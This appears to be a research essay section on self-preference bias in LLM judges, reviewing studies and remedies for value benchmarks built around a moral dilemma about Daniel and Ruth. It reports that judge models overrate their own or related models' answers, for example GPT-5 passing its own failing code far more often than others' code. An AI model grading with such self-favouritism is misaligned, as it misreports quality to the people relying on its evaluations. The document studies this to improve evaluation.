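Ranks and scores can give very different figures for the same answers. The eight medical judges also scored every answer from 0 to 5, and on average they scored their own answers 0.17 points higher than the other judges did. Averaging over the whole panel cancels differences in leniency. The gap is about 3 percent of the scale, compared with 17 percent for ranks. The judges couldn't give tied ranks, so even a tiny difference between two answers put them at least one full place apart.

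The comparison changes again when we look at a single judge. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own medical answers 0.97 places higher than the other judges did, but scored them only 0.02 points higher. The score difference on alignment scenarios was 0.01 points, so the effect on scores looks about the same for medicine and values.

Comparing the 0.02 with the 0.01 is no better, because the 0.02 still includes Claude's leniency, while the 0.01 measures preference for a whole family and has a margin of error of at least 0.2 points. The two studies also used different generations of models. The medical judges used five general criteria, whereas the alignment judge had pass and fail criteria for each scenario.

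A fairer comparison uses the same judges and changes the task or the criterion. The studies below do this, but none used moral dilemmas. Their closest substitutes are criteria such as empathy and safety.

### The same judges on two tasks

In *CyclicJudge*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) had five models answer two benchmarks and then score one another's answers and their own. The benchmarks were MT-Bench, with general questions scored from 1 to 10, and MindEval, with 50 simulated mental-health support sessions of ten turns each, scored from 1 to 5 for empathy, safety and clinical appropriateness.

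They report that Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a bias of +0.412 towards itself on MindEval. Claude gave its own sessions 4.84, while the average from all five judges was 4.43. This figure doesn't allow for leniency, and Claude was the strictest judge on MindEval. It scored the other four models below their panel averages and only itself above. The paper lists every judge's average score for every respondent, so we can calculate the judge-respondent interaction:

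Interaction = judge's score − respondent's average − judge's average + overall average

For Claude on MindEval, this is 4.84 − 4.43 − 3.23 + 3.62 = 0.80 points, about twice the published figure. The same calculation for each judge's scores of its own answers gives:

| Judge | MT-Bench, in points (share of the scale's range) | MindEval, in points (share of the scale's range) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.15 (13%) | 0.65 (16%) |
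| GPT-5.2 | 0.61 (7%) | 0.06 (2%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.35 (4%) | 0.22 (6%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.33 (4%) | 0.80 (20%) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.27 (3%) | 0.24 (6%) |
| Average | 0.54 (6%) | 0.40 (10%) |

Even with the same judges and respondents, whether the effect is larger on MindEval or MT-Bench depends on the unit. As a share of the scale, the average effect is larger on MindEval, as are the effects for four of the five judges. But the gap between the best and worst respondents is also larger on MindEval, at 1.95 points compared with 1.62 on MT-Bench. The average effect is 20 percent of that gap on MindEval and 34 percent on MT-Bench, so favouritism would probably change the ranking less on MindEval. Leaving out Qwen, both as judge and as respondent, doesn't reverse either result.

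Qwen's large figures probably reflect poor judging more than favouritism. On MT-Bench it scored all five respondents between 7.87 and 8.02, although every other judge put Qwen clearly last. A judge that gave every respondent the same score would have had an interaction of 1.09 with Qwen's answers, close to Qwen's actual 1.15.

Claude's figure is harder to explain without self-preference. Four of the five judges put Claude first on MindEval, so its sessions were probably good. But the Claude judge put Claude 1.45 points ahead of the next model, while the Gemini judge gave it a lead of 0.77 and the GPT judge 0.29. The Claude judge also scored the other four models within a narrower range than the Gemini judge did, so the larger lead wasn't simply a result of more extreme scoring.

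That is reasonable evidence that Claude favoured its own style of support more than its own general answers. It's weak evidence about values, because GPT-5.2 showed the opposite pattern and the two benchmarks differ in many other ways. MindEval's sessions are longer, and its criteria are clinical and more specific. Comfort and candour can conflict when supporting a distressed person, but MindEval combines its criteria into one score, so we can't see whether favouritism was greater when the two conflicted.

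Researchers also have to correct for leniency separately on each task. Zhu and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Flash was the most lenient judge on MT-Bench but one of the harshest on MindEval. Using its MT-Bench leniency to correct the scores it gives on MindEval would make it appear biased against itself.

### The same answers on different criteria

Changing the criterion instead of the task avoids some of these problems because the judge reads the same text each time. In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) had people compare 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages on five criteria. Twelve models then judged the same pairs.

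Six of those judges had a relative among the respondents, and two of the six also judged answers from their own model. This gave 12 combinations of judge and related respondent. For each one, the researchers calculated:

Effect = (judge's preference for the related model − people's preference for it) − (the same gap, averaged over six control judges)

Comparing the judge's choices with people's controls for the quality of the answers. Subtracting the control judges' gap removes any preference that models share but people don't. Leniency doesn't bias the comparison, because the judges chose between two answers or called a tie.

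| Criterion | Average effect, in percentage points | Share of pairs that people called a tie |
|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | 5.7 | 13.8% |
| Naturalness (more human-like) | 5.3 | 38.4% |
| Truthfulness | 4.4 | 72.4% |
| Relevance | 4.1 | 42.7% |
| Safety (less harmful) | 1.7 | 94.6% |

Safety is the closest of the five to a value judgment, and it has the smallest effect. But in 94.6 percent of the pairs, people saw no difference in safety between the two answers. The prompts were mostly everyday requests, and the annotation guidelines excluded refusals, so the judges rarely had to decide how much harm was acceptable. The study didn't test safety judgments like the choice between answers A and B to Daniel's question, where a judge has to decide whether the truth or a lie would do Ruth more harm.

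Ties don't fully explain the low figure, because truthfulness also had many ties and its effect was 4.4 points. The effect on safety also varied widely. GPT-4o-mini favoured its own answers by 11.1 points, while GPT-5 marked GPT-4o-mini's answers down by 6.2 points. The effect was negative in five of the 12 combinations.

Each judge gave its verdicts on all five criteria in one response, so its verdict on one criterion may have influenced the others. For example, a judge that preferred an answer overall might also have called it safer. The true differences between criteria could therefore be larger than those in the table.

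Mikhailov and colleagues note that the two largest effects were on the most subjective criteria, overall quality and naturalness. This suggests that judges favour related models more on matters of taste. But taste is different from values, since people can disagree about whether answer C sounds natural while agreeing that Daniel should tell Ruth.

Spiliopoulou and colleagues found a different pattern when they fitted their leniency-adjusted regression separately for six criteria. The GPT judges and Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed unusually high self-preference on logical correctness, which covers whether an answer is accurate and is one of the easiest of the six to check against facts. Helpfulness is more subjective but did not show more self-preference, so self-preference does not always increase as criteria become more subjective.

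Two features of the method could have raised the correctness figure. Correctness had three possible scores and helpfulness had seven, so one step is half of the correctness scale but only a sixth of the helpfulness scale. The human raters also agreed less about correctness (0.31) than about helpfulness (0.47), so the regression probably removed less of the real difference in quality for correctness.

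Most judges also showed more self-preference on open-ended questions than on summaries. Spiliopoulou and colleagues warn that the summary datasets are older, so the models may have seen them in training.

None of the six criteria concerns ethics. However, the researchers also analysed an older dataset, HELM Instruct, in which crowdworkers and two models, GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, rated answers on five criteria, including harmlessness. Both models favoured their own answers. The published estimates combine all five criteria, so they don't show whether the bias was larger for harmlessness than for helpfulness, but the existing data would be enough to estimate the two separately.

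### Criteria with and without an answer key

If the lack of an answer key increases favouritism, judges should be fairer when a program can check the result. Pombal and colleagues' study lets us test this because the same 12 judges graded code, responses to simple instructions, and medical conversations.

The self-preference ratio adjusts for leniency, and a ratio of 1 means no self-preference. The median judge had a ratio of 1.44 on code, 1.07 on simple instructions and 1.02 on medical conversations. It therefore showed almost no self-preference on the medical criteria, which were the only ones without an answer key.

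GPT-5 had the largest difference between tasks. On code, it wrongly passed 38.0 percent of the tests that its own programs failed, compared with 1.9 percent for unrelated models, a ratio of 20.15. On medical conversations, the figures were 8.3 and 5.4 percent, a ratio of 1.54. The gap in percentage points was also larger on code, at 36 points compared with 3.

Even when the researchers used only tests that both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had failed, GPT-5 was 5.45 times as likely to wrongly pass its own program as Claude's. They used only these tests to check whether GPT-5's mistakes were just harder to spot, since strong programmers make subtler errors. A likely reason for the self-preference is that a model that misinterprets a problem when writing the program will misinterpret it again when grading. The high self-preference on logical correctness in the study by Spiliopoulou and colleagues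 could have the same cause.

The medical figures may be too low because each judge's own family had one of the five votes that decided what counted as a mistake. Removing that family's vote raised GPT-5's ratio from 1.54 to 1.67 and GPT-oss-120B's from 1.00 to 1.26, but the median ratio stayed below 1.05. This check can't detect a preference that all five families share.

A low ratio can still matter for individual models. With each judge's average leniency removed, the 12 judges raised their own medical scores by an average of 1.4 points out of 100 relative to the reference, but GPT-5 raised its own by 4.6 points and Gemma 3 4B by 10.9.

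In the medical benchmark, each criterion belongs to an axis, such as accuracy or communication quality, and some also have a theme, such as emergency referrals. Pombal and colleagues estimated how much each axis and theme changed the effect of a judge grading its own answer.

The effect on the odds of overrating an answer was about 2.2 times as large for emergency referrals as for criteria with no theme. It was 6.5 times as large for the communication theme, but the 95 percent interval runs from 1.1 to 38. For the hedging theme it was 1.1 times as large, and the interval includes 1, which would mean no difference.

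Mikhailov and colleagues cite this study as evidence that self-preference is stronger on subjective criteria such as tone. The results by theme give some support for that, but the results by axis don't. Self-preference on communication quality was 0.97 times as strong as on accuracy, with an interval from 0.83 to 1.13. So the subjectivity of a criterion doesn't seem to predict the bias reliably. Emergency referrals are the nearest thing to a value judgment here, because deciding when to send someone to hospital involves weighing caution against needless alarm. But doctors usually share a standard for that decision, while people asked about Ruth may not share one for theirs.

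### Why the effect could go either way

Judges can more easily favour their own family on a dilemma because it has no answer key and the better answer is often unclear. In *PRIMEAPE*, when people called a pair a tie but the judge picked a winner, the judge chose the longer answer 68.7 percent of the time. Features unrelated to the criterion may therefore have more influence when the criterion doesn't determine which answer is better. On a dilemma, wording familiar to the judge could be one of those features.

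Value agreement could also raise relatives' scores on dilemmas, but not on requests where no values conflict.

On the other hand, explicit criteria may leave a judge less room to apply its own taste. Zhu and colleagues suggest this is one reason four of their five judges ranked the models identically on MindEval. Different model families may also have similar values, which would shrink any advantage a family's answers get from sharing the judge's values.

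The toy model from the discussion of value agreement shows how these reasons combine:

Extra lift on dilemmas = bonus for a shared verdict × (share of relatives who agree − share of outsiders who agree) + (wording bonus on dilemmas − wording bonus on ordinary requests)

In that model, a shared verdict adds 0.5 points, and the judge agrees with relatives 80 percent of the time and with outsiders 50 percent of the time. If detailed criteria halve the wording bonus, from 0.20 points on ordinary requests to 0.10 on dilemmas, favouritism is slightly greater on dilemmas, by 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.5) − 0.10 = 0.05 points. If the judge instead agrees with outsiders 70 percent of the time, the difference is 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.7) − 0.10 = −0.05 points, so favouritism is slightly smaller on dilemmas. The result depends mainly on how much more often a judge agrees with its relatives than with outsiders.

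In *PRIMEAPE*, judges from the same family agreed with each other about as much as judges from different families did (0.30 and 0.29, where 1 is perfect agreement). But those judges were comparing ordinary answers, so this is only weak evidence that family makes little difference on ethical questions. Models could agree about which summary is clearer and still disagree about whether someone should lie.

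The wording bonus could also be larger on dilemmas if families write more distinctively about them. Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, developed a tool that could test this. A model reads two answers and picks the one that shows more of a trait, such as confidence or formality. The tool then compares those picks with the answers a particular model wrote:

Strength = agreement beyond chance × share of pairs in which one answer shows more of the trait

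If GPT wrote the more formal answer in 70 percent of the pairs that differ in formality, agreement beyond chance is (0.7 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.4. If half of all pairs differ in formality, the strength of formality as a GPT trait is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. Comparing the strengths of GPT's traits on dilemmas with those on ordinary requests would show where its style stands out more.

The same tool can measure which traits a judge rewards. In one collection of comparisons, GPT-4 Turbo rewarded formal language with a strength of 0.17, while four sets of human ratings had strengths between 0.10 and 0.13. It also rewarded structured formatting slightly more than people did. GPT-4 Turbo was the only model judge in the comparison, so Findeis and colleagues would need judges from several families to find family preference. The traits in these results also concern style more than moral judgment.

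The evidence doesn't suggest that favouritism is generally larger on value judgments than on helpfulness. *PRIMEAPE* found the least favouritism on safety, and the typical judge showed almost none on medical criteria. The strongest evidence for a larger effect is Claude's scoring of its own mental-health support, but that is one judge on one benchmark. None of these studies asked judges to choose between honesty and kindness, so it is still quite possible that the effect is larger on real dilemmas.

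### A direct test

A direct test would give the same judges and respondents two sets of prompts, matched in everything except whether values conflict. For Ruth's case, a matched pair could be:

- **Dilemma:** Should Daniel tell Ruth that her son has read her letter and won't come?
- **Ordinary request:** Ruth wants to record a message for her granddaughter. How can Daniel help her do this from her hospital bed?

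Both prompts involve the same people and sad situation, but Daniel needs only practical help with the second. People should check that the prompts in each pair are similar in length and difficulty, and that the ordinary request doesn't contain a hidden dilemma.

Models from four families would answer every prompt, and a judge from each family would compare the answers in both orders, as in the study by Awuni and colleagues. Pairwise comparison gives both tasks the same unit. The instructions should be equally detailed for both. Researchers would calculate the family lift for each task, then subtract:

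Contrast = family lift on dilemmas − family lift on ordinary requests

Awuni and colleagues used 194 prompts and got an estimate with a margin of error of about 1.6 percentage points. If dilemmas vary about as much as those prompts, 194 matched pairs would measure the contrast between value judgments and helpfulness with a margin of about 2.2 points, enough to detect a true difference of 3 points about 80 percent of the time. Detecting a difference of 2 points as often would take about 480 pairs, or some 46,000 judgments. Good matching could reduce the number of pairs needed.

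Unstable verdicts could still distort the result, because they shrink the family lift and may be more common on dilemmas than on helpfulness tasks. Researchers should therefore repeat each comparison several times and report how often verdicts change on each task.

A larger lift on dilemmas than on ordinary requests could come from either values or wording. To find out which, researchers could recalculate the lift using only dilemma answers that reach the same verdict, or use the two-by-two design of verdict and wording. If the lift were 7 points on ordinary requests and 11 on dilemmas, but fell to 7 when the two dilemma answers agreed, the extra 4 points would probably come from judges preferring their own verdict. If it stayed at 11, familiar wording or shared reasons would be the more likely cause.

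Researchers could also repeat the test with detailed criteria for both tasks. If the contrast appeared only with the general instruction, this would suggest that benchmarks such as Petrova and Burden's find little favouritism because of their detailed criteria, and that judges without such criteria could be much less fair.

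## What reduces the effect, and what does it do to value-laden answers?

Nobody has run that test yet, so anyone building a value benchmark has to allow for the possibility that judges favour their own family's answers. They can change who judges, what the judges read or what the judges have to decide. Researchers have measured how well these remedies work on general questions, code and reading comprehension, but not on moral dilemmas. Their effect on answers like the ones Daniel received has to be inferred from how the remedies work.

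### Leaving out related judges

A benchmark can use a judge from outside the respondents' model families, as *Poli-Bias* does. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) asked 17 models, none from OpenAI, for advice on moral dilemmas such as whether to report a colleague's underperformance. They then used GPT-4o to classify whether the advice affirmed a value such as care or fairness. GPT-4o didn't have to judge which advice was better, which left less room for its own values to affect the results.

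This doesn't work when a benchmark covers every major family, but designers can still drop just the related judgments. In *AGENTS-AS-PEERS*, Margalit, Avram and colleagues (2026) had 12 models grade one another and left each model's score for itself out of the ranking. On TruthfulQA, a test with known answers, the scores from other models correlated with accuracy at 0.904, compared with 0.538 for the models' scores for themselves. Self-preference may not explain the whole difference, because the first figure averages scores from 11 judges for each model, while the second relies on a single judge that differs for each model.

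The panel also included pairs of GPT, Claude and Gemini models, and the models in each pair still graded each other. Judges in the medical study seemed to favour models from their own family almost as much as themselves, so dropping only the self-scores could leave much of the problem in place. Margalit and colleagues add that a judge can still improve its own rank by giving its rivals lower scores.

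Dropping related judgments creates a problem on dilemmas, because respondents are then graded by different sets of judges. Suppose Claude judges put honesty first and GPT judges put kindness first. If Claude judges don't grade Claude models, the judges most likely to reward "Tell her" would grade GPT models but not Claude models, so the two families' scores would reflect different moral standards.

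### Mixing families on a panel

A panel averages several judges' scores, which dilutes a preference that only one of them has. For example, if one judge each from the GPT, Gemini and Qwen families agreed on every score, except that the GPT judge added 0.6 points to the GPT model's answers, the panel's average would raise those answers by 0.2 points.

| Respondent | GPT judge | Gemini judge | Qwen judge | Panel average | Average without the GPT judge |
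|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral model | 4.7 | 4.7 | 4.7 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| Claude model | 4.1 | 4.1 | 4.1 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| GPT model | 4.6 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.2 | 4.0 |

The extra 0.6 points raise the GPT model's average by 0.6 / 3 = 0.2. This moves it past the Claude model, which was only 0.1 ahead. The Mistral model stays first, but its lead over the GPT model falls from 0.7 to 0.5. One related judge on a panel of three reverses a ranking only if its preference is more than three times the true gap.

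Adding a Claude judge with an equally strong preference for Claude would put the Claude model back in second place. But the strength of real judges' preferences varies widely, so a balanced panel would still help the family with the most biased judge.

Awuni and colleagues measured how often changing the panel of judges changed the outcome of a pairwise comparison. A panel in which one judge shared a family with one respondent gave a different outcome from a panel balanced across four families in 18.5 percent of comparisons (95 percent confidence interval 16.4 to 20.8). Removing one family from the balanced panel changed between 2.2 and 13.4 percent of outcomes. Using only the Qwen judge changed 22.1 percent, and using only the Gemma judge changed 58.3 percent. The Gemma judge mostly picked whichever answer came first, which probably accounts for much of its figure, so family preference isn't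 the only cause of these changes.

Pombal and colleagues tested a majority vote of five judges from five families on simple instructions. The vote was at least as accurate as the individual judges and showed less self-preference, but some remained. Including accurate judges helped more than including many families. For ratings of sentiment and toxicity, *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) found that adding a second judge reduced bias the most and that adding judges beyond the third made little difference. The bias it measured wasn't specifically family preference.

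Pombal and colleagues also found that disagreement among judges can help identify the criteria most prone to self-preference. Dropping those criteria from a value benchmark could remove the hardest moral questions, where judges may disagree because values conflict.

Majority voting has a similar weakness. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) graded replies to people in suicidal crisis against yes-or-no criteria, using the majority verdict of a Claude, a Llama and a Gemini judge. With three judges, a related judge can change the verdict only when the other two disagree. If outside judges disagree more often on dilemmas, a related judge will decide the verdict more often there.

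### Values that every judge shares

Averaging judges' scores shrinks a preference that only one judge has, but not a value that they all share. If every judge adds 0.5 points for telling Ruth the truth, answer A gains 0.5 points whether the panel has three judges or thirty. If two of three judges add 0.5 and the third subtracts 0.5, A gains about 0.17, so the balance of values in the average score depends on which judges are on the panel.

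Judges do seem to have a lot in common. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 compare 300 pairs of answers from a safety dataset. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.60. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

Effective judges = number of judges / [1 + (number of judges − 1) × average correlation]

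For three judges, this is 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.60), or about 1.4. Their majority vote matched the dataset's labels 68 percent of the time, slightly below their individual average of 71 percent. On safety questions, some of these shared "errors" may reflect a view of harm that the models share but that differs from the one used to label the dataset.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found that nine judges from seven families were worth about 2.2 independent votes when deciding whether one sentence followed from another. Better ways of combining the votes closed at most 11 percent of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges.

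It is less clear whether adding a judge from a new family helps more than adding another from the same family. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 judge configurations to check product labels, errors correlated at 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them. But Hossain and colleagues found almost no such difference among leading models on general questions. Mixing model sizes helped more. Adding five small open-weight judges to six leading ones raised the effective number of judges on the safety pairs from about 2.0 to 3.1.

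Human raters can show where a whole panel of model judges departs from people's values. Rein and colleagues chose their panel from 455 candidates by comparing verdicts with those of three clinicians. The panel's agreement with individual clinicians averaged 0.73, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.64 between the clinicians. This is good evidence that the panel applied the clinicians' criteria as they did. But clinicians largely share a standard for crisis care, whereas no group of raters could supply one for Daniel's question.

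### Rotating judges across scenarios

Five judges cost five times as much as one if they all score every answer. *CyclicJudge*, proposed by Zhu and colleagues, gets close to the panel's average for the price of a single judge. It shuffles the scenarios and then assigns one judge to each in a repeating order. GPT might score the first answer, Claude the second and Gemini the third, and so on through the panel before the order repeats. Each judge scores the same number of a respondent's answers, so their average leniency matches that of the full panel.

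Suppose a benchmark can afford five judgments per scenario. It could have five judges score one answer, or have the respondent write five answers and give each to a different judge. The second option also averages out luck in what the respondent happened to write. Picking a judge at random for each answer would do this too, but might choose a lenient judge too often. Zhu and colleagues show that the variance of the final score, apart from differences between scenarios, is:

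- **All judges on each answer:** (K × G + E) / N
- **A random judge for each answer:** (G + L + E) / N
- **Rotation:** (G + E) / N

K is the number of judges, G is the variation between a respondent's answers to the same scenario, L is the variation in judges' leniency, E is the remaining noise, and N is the total number of judgments. Rotation never has the largest variance, because it avoids both the extra G and the L. The comparison includes the cost of judging but not the cost of generating more answers.

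On MT-Bench, with five judgments per scenario, a single judge picked a different winner from the full panel in 51 percent of simulated runs. The figure was 33 percent for random judges, 27 percent for all judges on each answer and 20 percent for rotation. On MindEval, the mental-health benchmark, a single judge picked a different winner in 20 percent of runs, while the other three methods always picked the panel's winner.

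Rotation gives scores that reflect the panel's average, including any preferences the judges have. If one judge in five is related to a respondent, that judge still grades a fifth of the respondent's answers. Zhu and colleagues note that rotation can't remove a bias the whole panel shares. It also hides disagreement about dilemmas when each answer gets only one judge. Daniel's answer might go to a judge that prioritises honesty or one that prioritises kindness, and you couldn't tell from the single score that the two disagree. Rotation is therefore better for ranking models than for explaining how they handled a particular dilemma.

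### Rewriting answers to hide who wrote them

Another approach is to disguise the judge's own writing. In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng used an outside model, Llama 3.3 70B, to replace two words in the judge's answer with synonyms. They then looked at reading-comprehension questions that the judge got wrong and another model got right.

The judges became slightly better at choosing the correct answer. In a follow-up with four more judges, accuracy on these questions rose by 3 to 7 percentage points. Mistral Small, for example, improved from 27 to 34 percent but still chose its own wrong answer about two-thirds of the time. Human raters found no difference in quality between the original and edited answers. Across all questions with one correct answer, accuracy rose for six of nine judges, but DeepSeek-V3's fell by 2.8 points.

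Heavier rewriting is not necessarily better, since self-preference increased when the judge paraphrased the other model's whole answer.

Even a two-word change can matter in a moral answer. Many people consider withholding the truth less serious than lying, though replacing "lie" with "withhold" might pass as a synonym swap. Removing a caveat is riskier, because some caveats, such as "unless she has said she doesn't want bad news", are part of the advice. Trimming answer C down to its recommendation would also remove the point that others might reasonably choose differently, so the judge would be grading a different answer from the one the respondent gave.

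Mahbub and Feng also restyled computer code, and could run both versions to check that they produced the same output. No program can confirm that two moral answers give the same advice for the same reasons, so people would have to compare the verdicts, the conditions attached to them and the reasons. As in the proposed test of hedging, the rewriter should come from outside the judges' families.

### Judging one quality at a time

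*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) changes the judge's task instead. The judge picks the better of two answers separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and the answer that wins most of the five comparisons wins overall. This is meant to make a familiar style less likely to sway the whole decision.

The researchers measured the bias on pairs of answers that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored almost equally. They took the share of pairs in which a judge chose its own answer in both presentation orders, and subtracted how often it chose a given answer when neither was its own. For LongCat-Flash-Chat, the most biased of 20 models, the difference was 74.1 − 43.4 = 30.7 percentage points.

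The new procedure reduced the bias of four models by an average of 31.5 percent. LongCat's bias fell by 69.9 percent, so the bias of the other three fell by only about 10 to 19 percent on average, depending on how the researchers calculated the overall figure. The paper describes the original procedure both as scoring answers separately and as choosing between them, so it is hard to tell which change helped. Asking judges to explain their reasoning first sometimes increased the bias. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their method costs more to run and that they didn't fully separate self-preference from family preference.

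None of the five qualities is moral. A and B are both clear and relevant, so the judge would have to choose between them on grounds that have little to do with whether Daniel should tell Ruth. Designers could use moral qualities instead, but their choice of qualities would then influence the verdict. If A wins on honesty and respect for Ruth's wishes, while B wins on compassion, comfort and avoiding distress, B wins three to two. But if the designer counts comfort and avoiding distress as one quality, the result is a tie.

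### What a value benchmark should report

Because no remedy removes the problem completely, a value benchmark should let readers see how much its ranking depends on the judges. It should start by publishing each judge's average score for every respondent, not just the panel's average. For pairwise comparisons, Awuni and colleagues also recommend reporting how often each judge changes its choice when the answer order changes.

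The second is the judge-respondent interaction for each same-family pairing, with a confidence interval. Researchers can estimate the interval by repeatedly resampling scenarios, keeping each scenario's judgments together. Without the interval, readers could mistake a small interaction for proof that the judge is fair. Rein and colleagues found that only 11 of the 24 gaps between neighbouring models on their benchmark were statistically clear, so they group the models into bands and don't claim an order within a band.

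The third is whether the ranking stays the same without same-family judgments. *AlienBench* (2026), which tests the novelty of models' writing, lists the rank of each model that shares a developer with a judge, both with and without that judge. A rank correlation between the two rankings isn't enough, because it would still be 0.99 if the top two of ten models swapped places.

The scores that Zhu and colleagues published for five models show why the method matters. On MT-Bench, the panel put Gemini first with 8.75, GPT second with 8.72 and Claude third with 8.61. If we delete each model's score for itself, Gemini drops to third. But the Gemini judge was the most lenient, and this deletion removes its generous scores only from Gemini's average.

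Comparing each pair of models using only the three judges related to neither is fairer. Gemini then stays first, and Claude moves ahead of GPT by 0.07 points, a gap too small to rank one above the other. On MindEval, the same check leaves the order of all five models unchanged, but Claude's lead over GPT falls from 0.50 points to 0.25.
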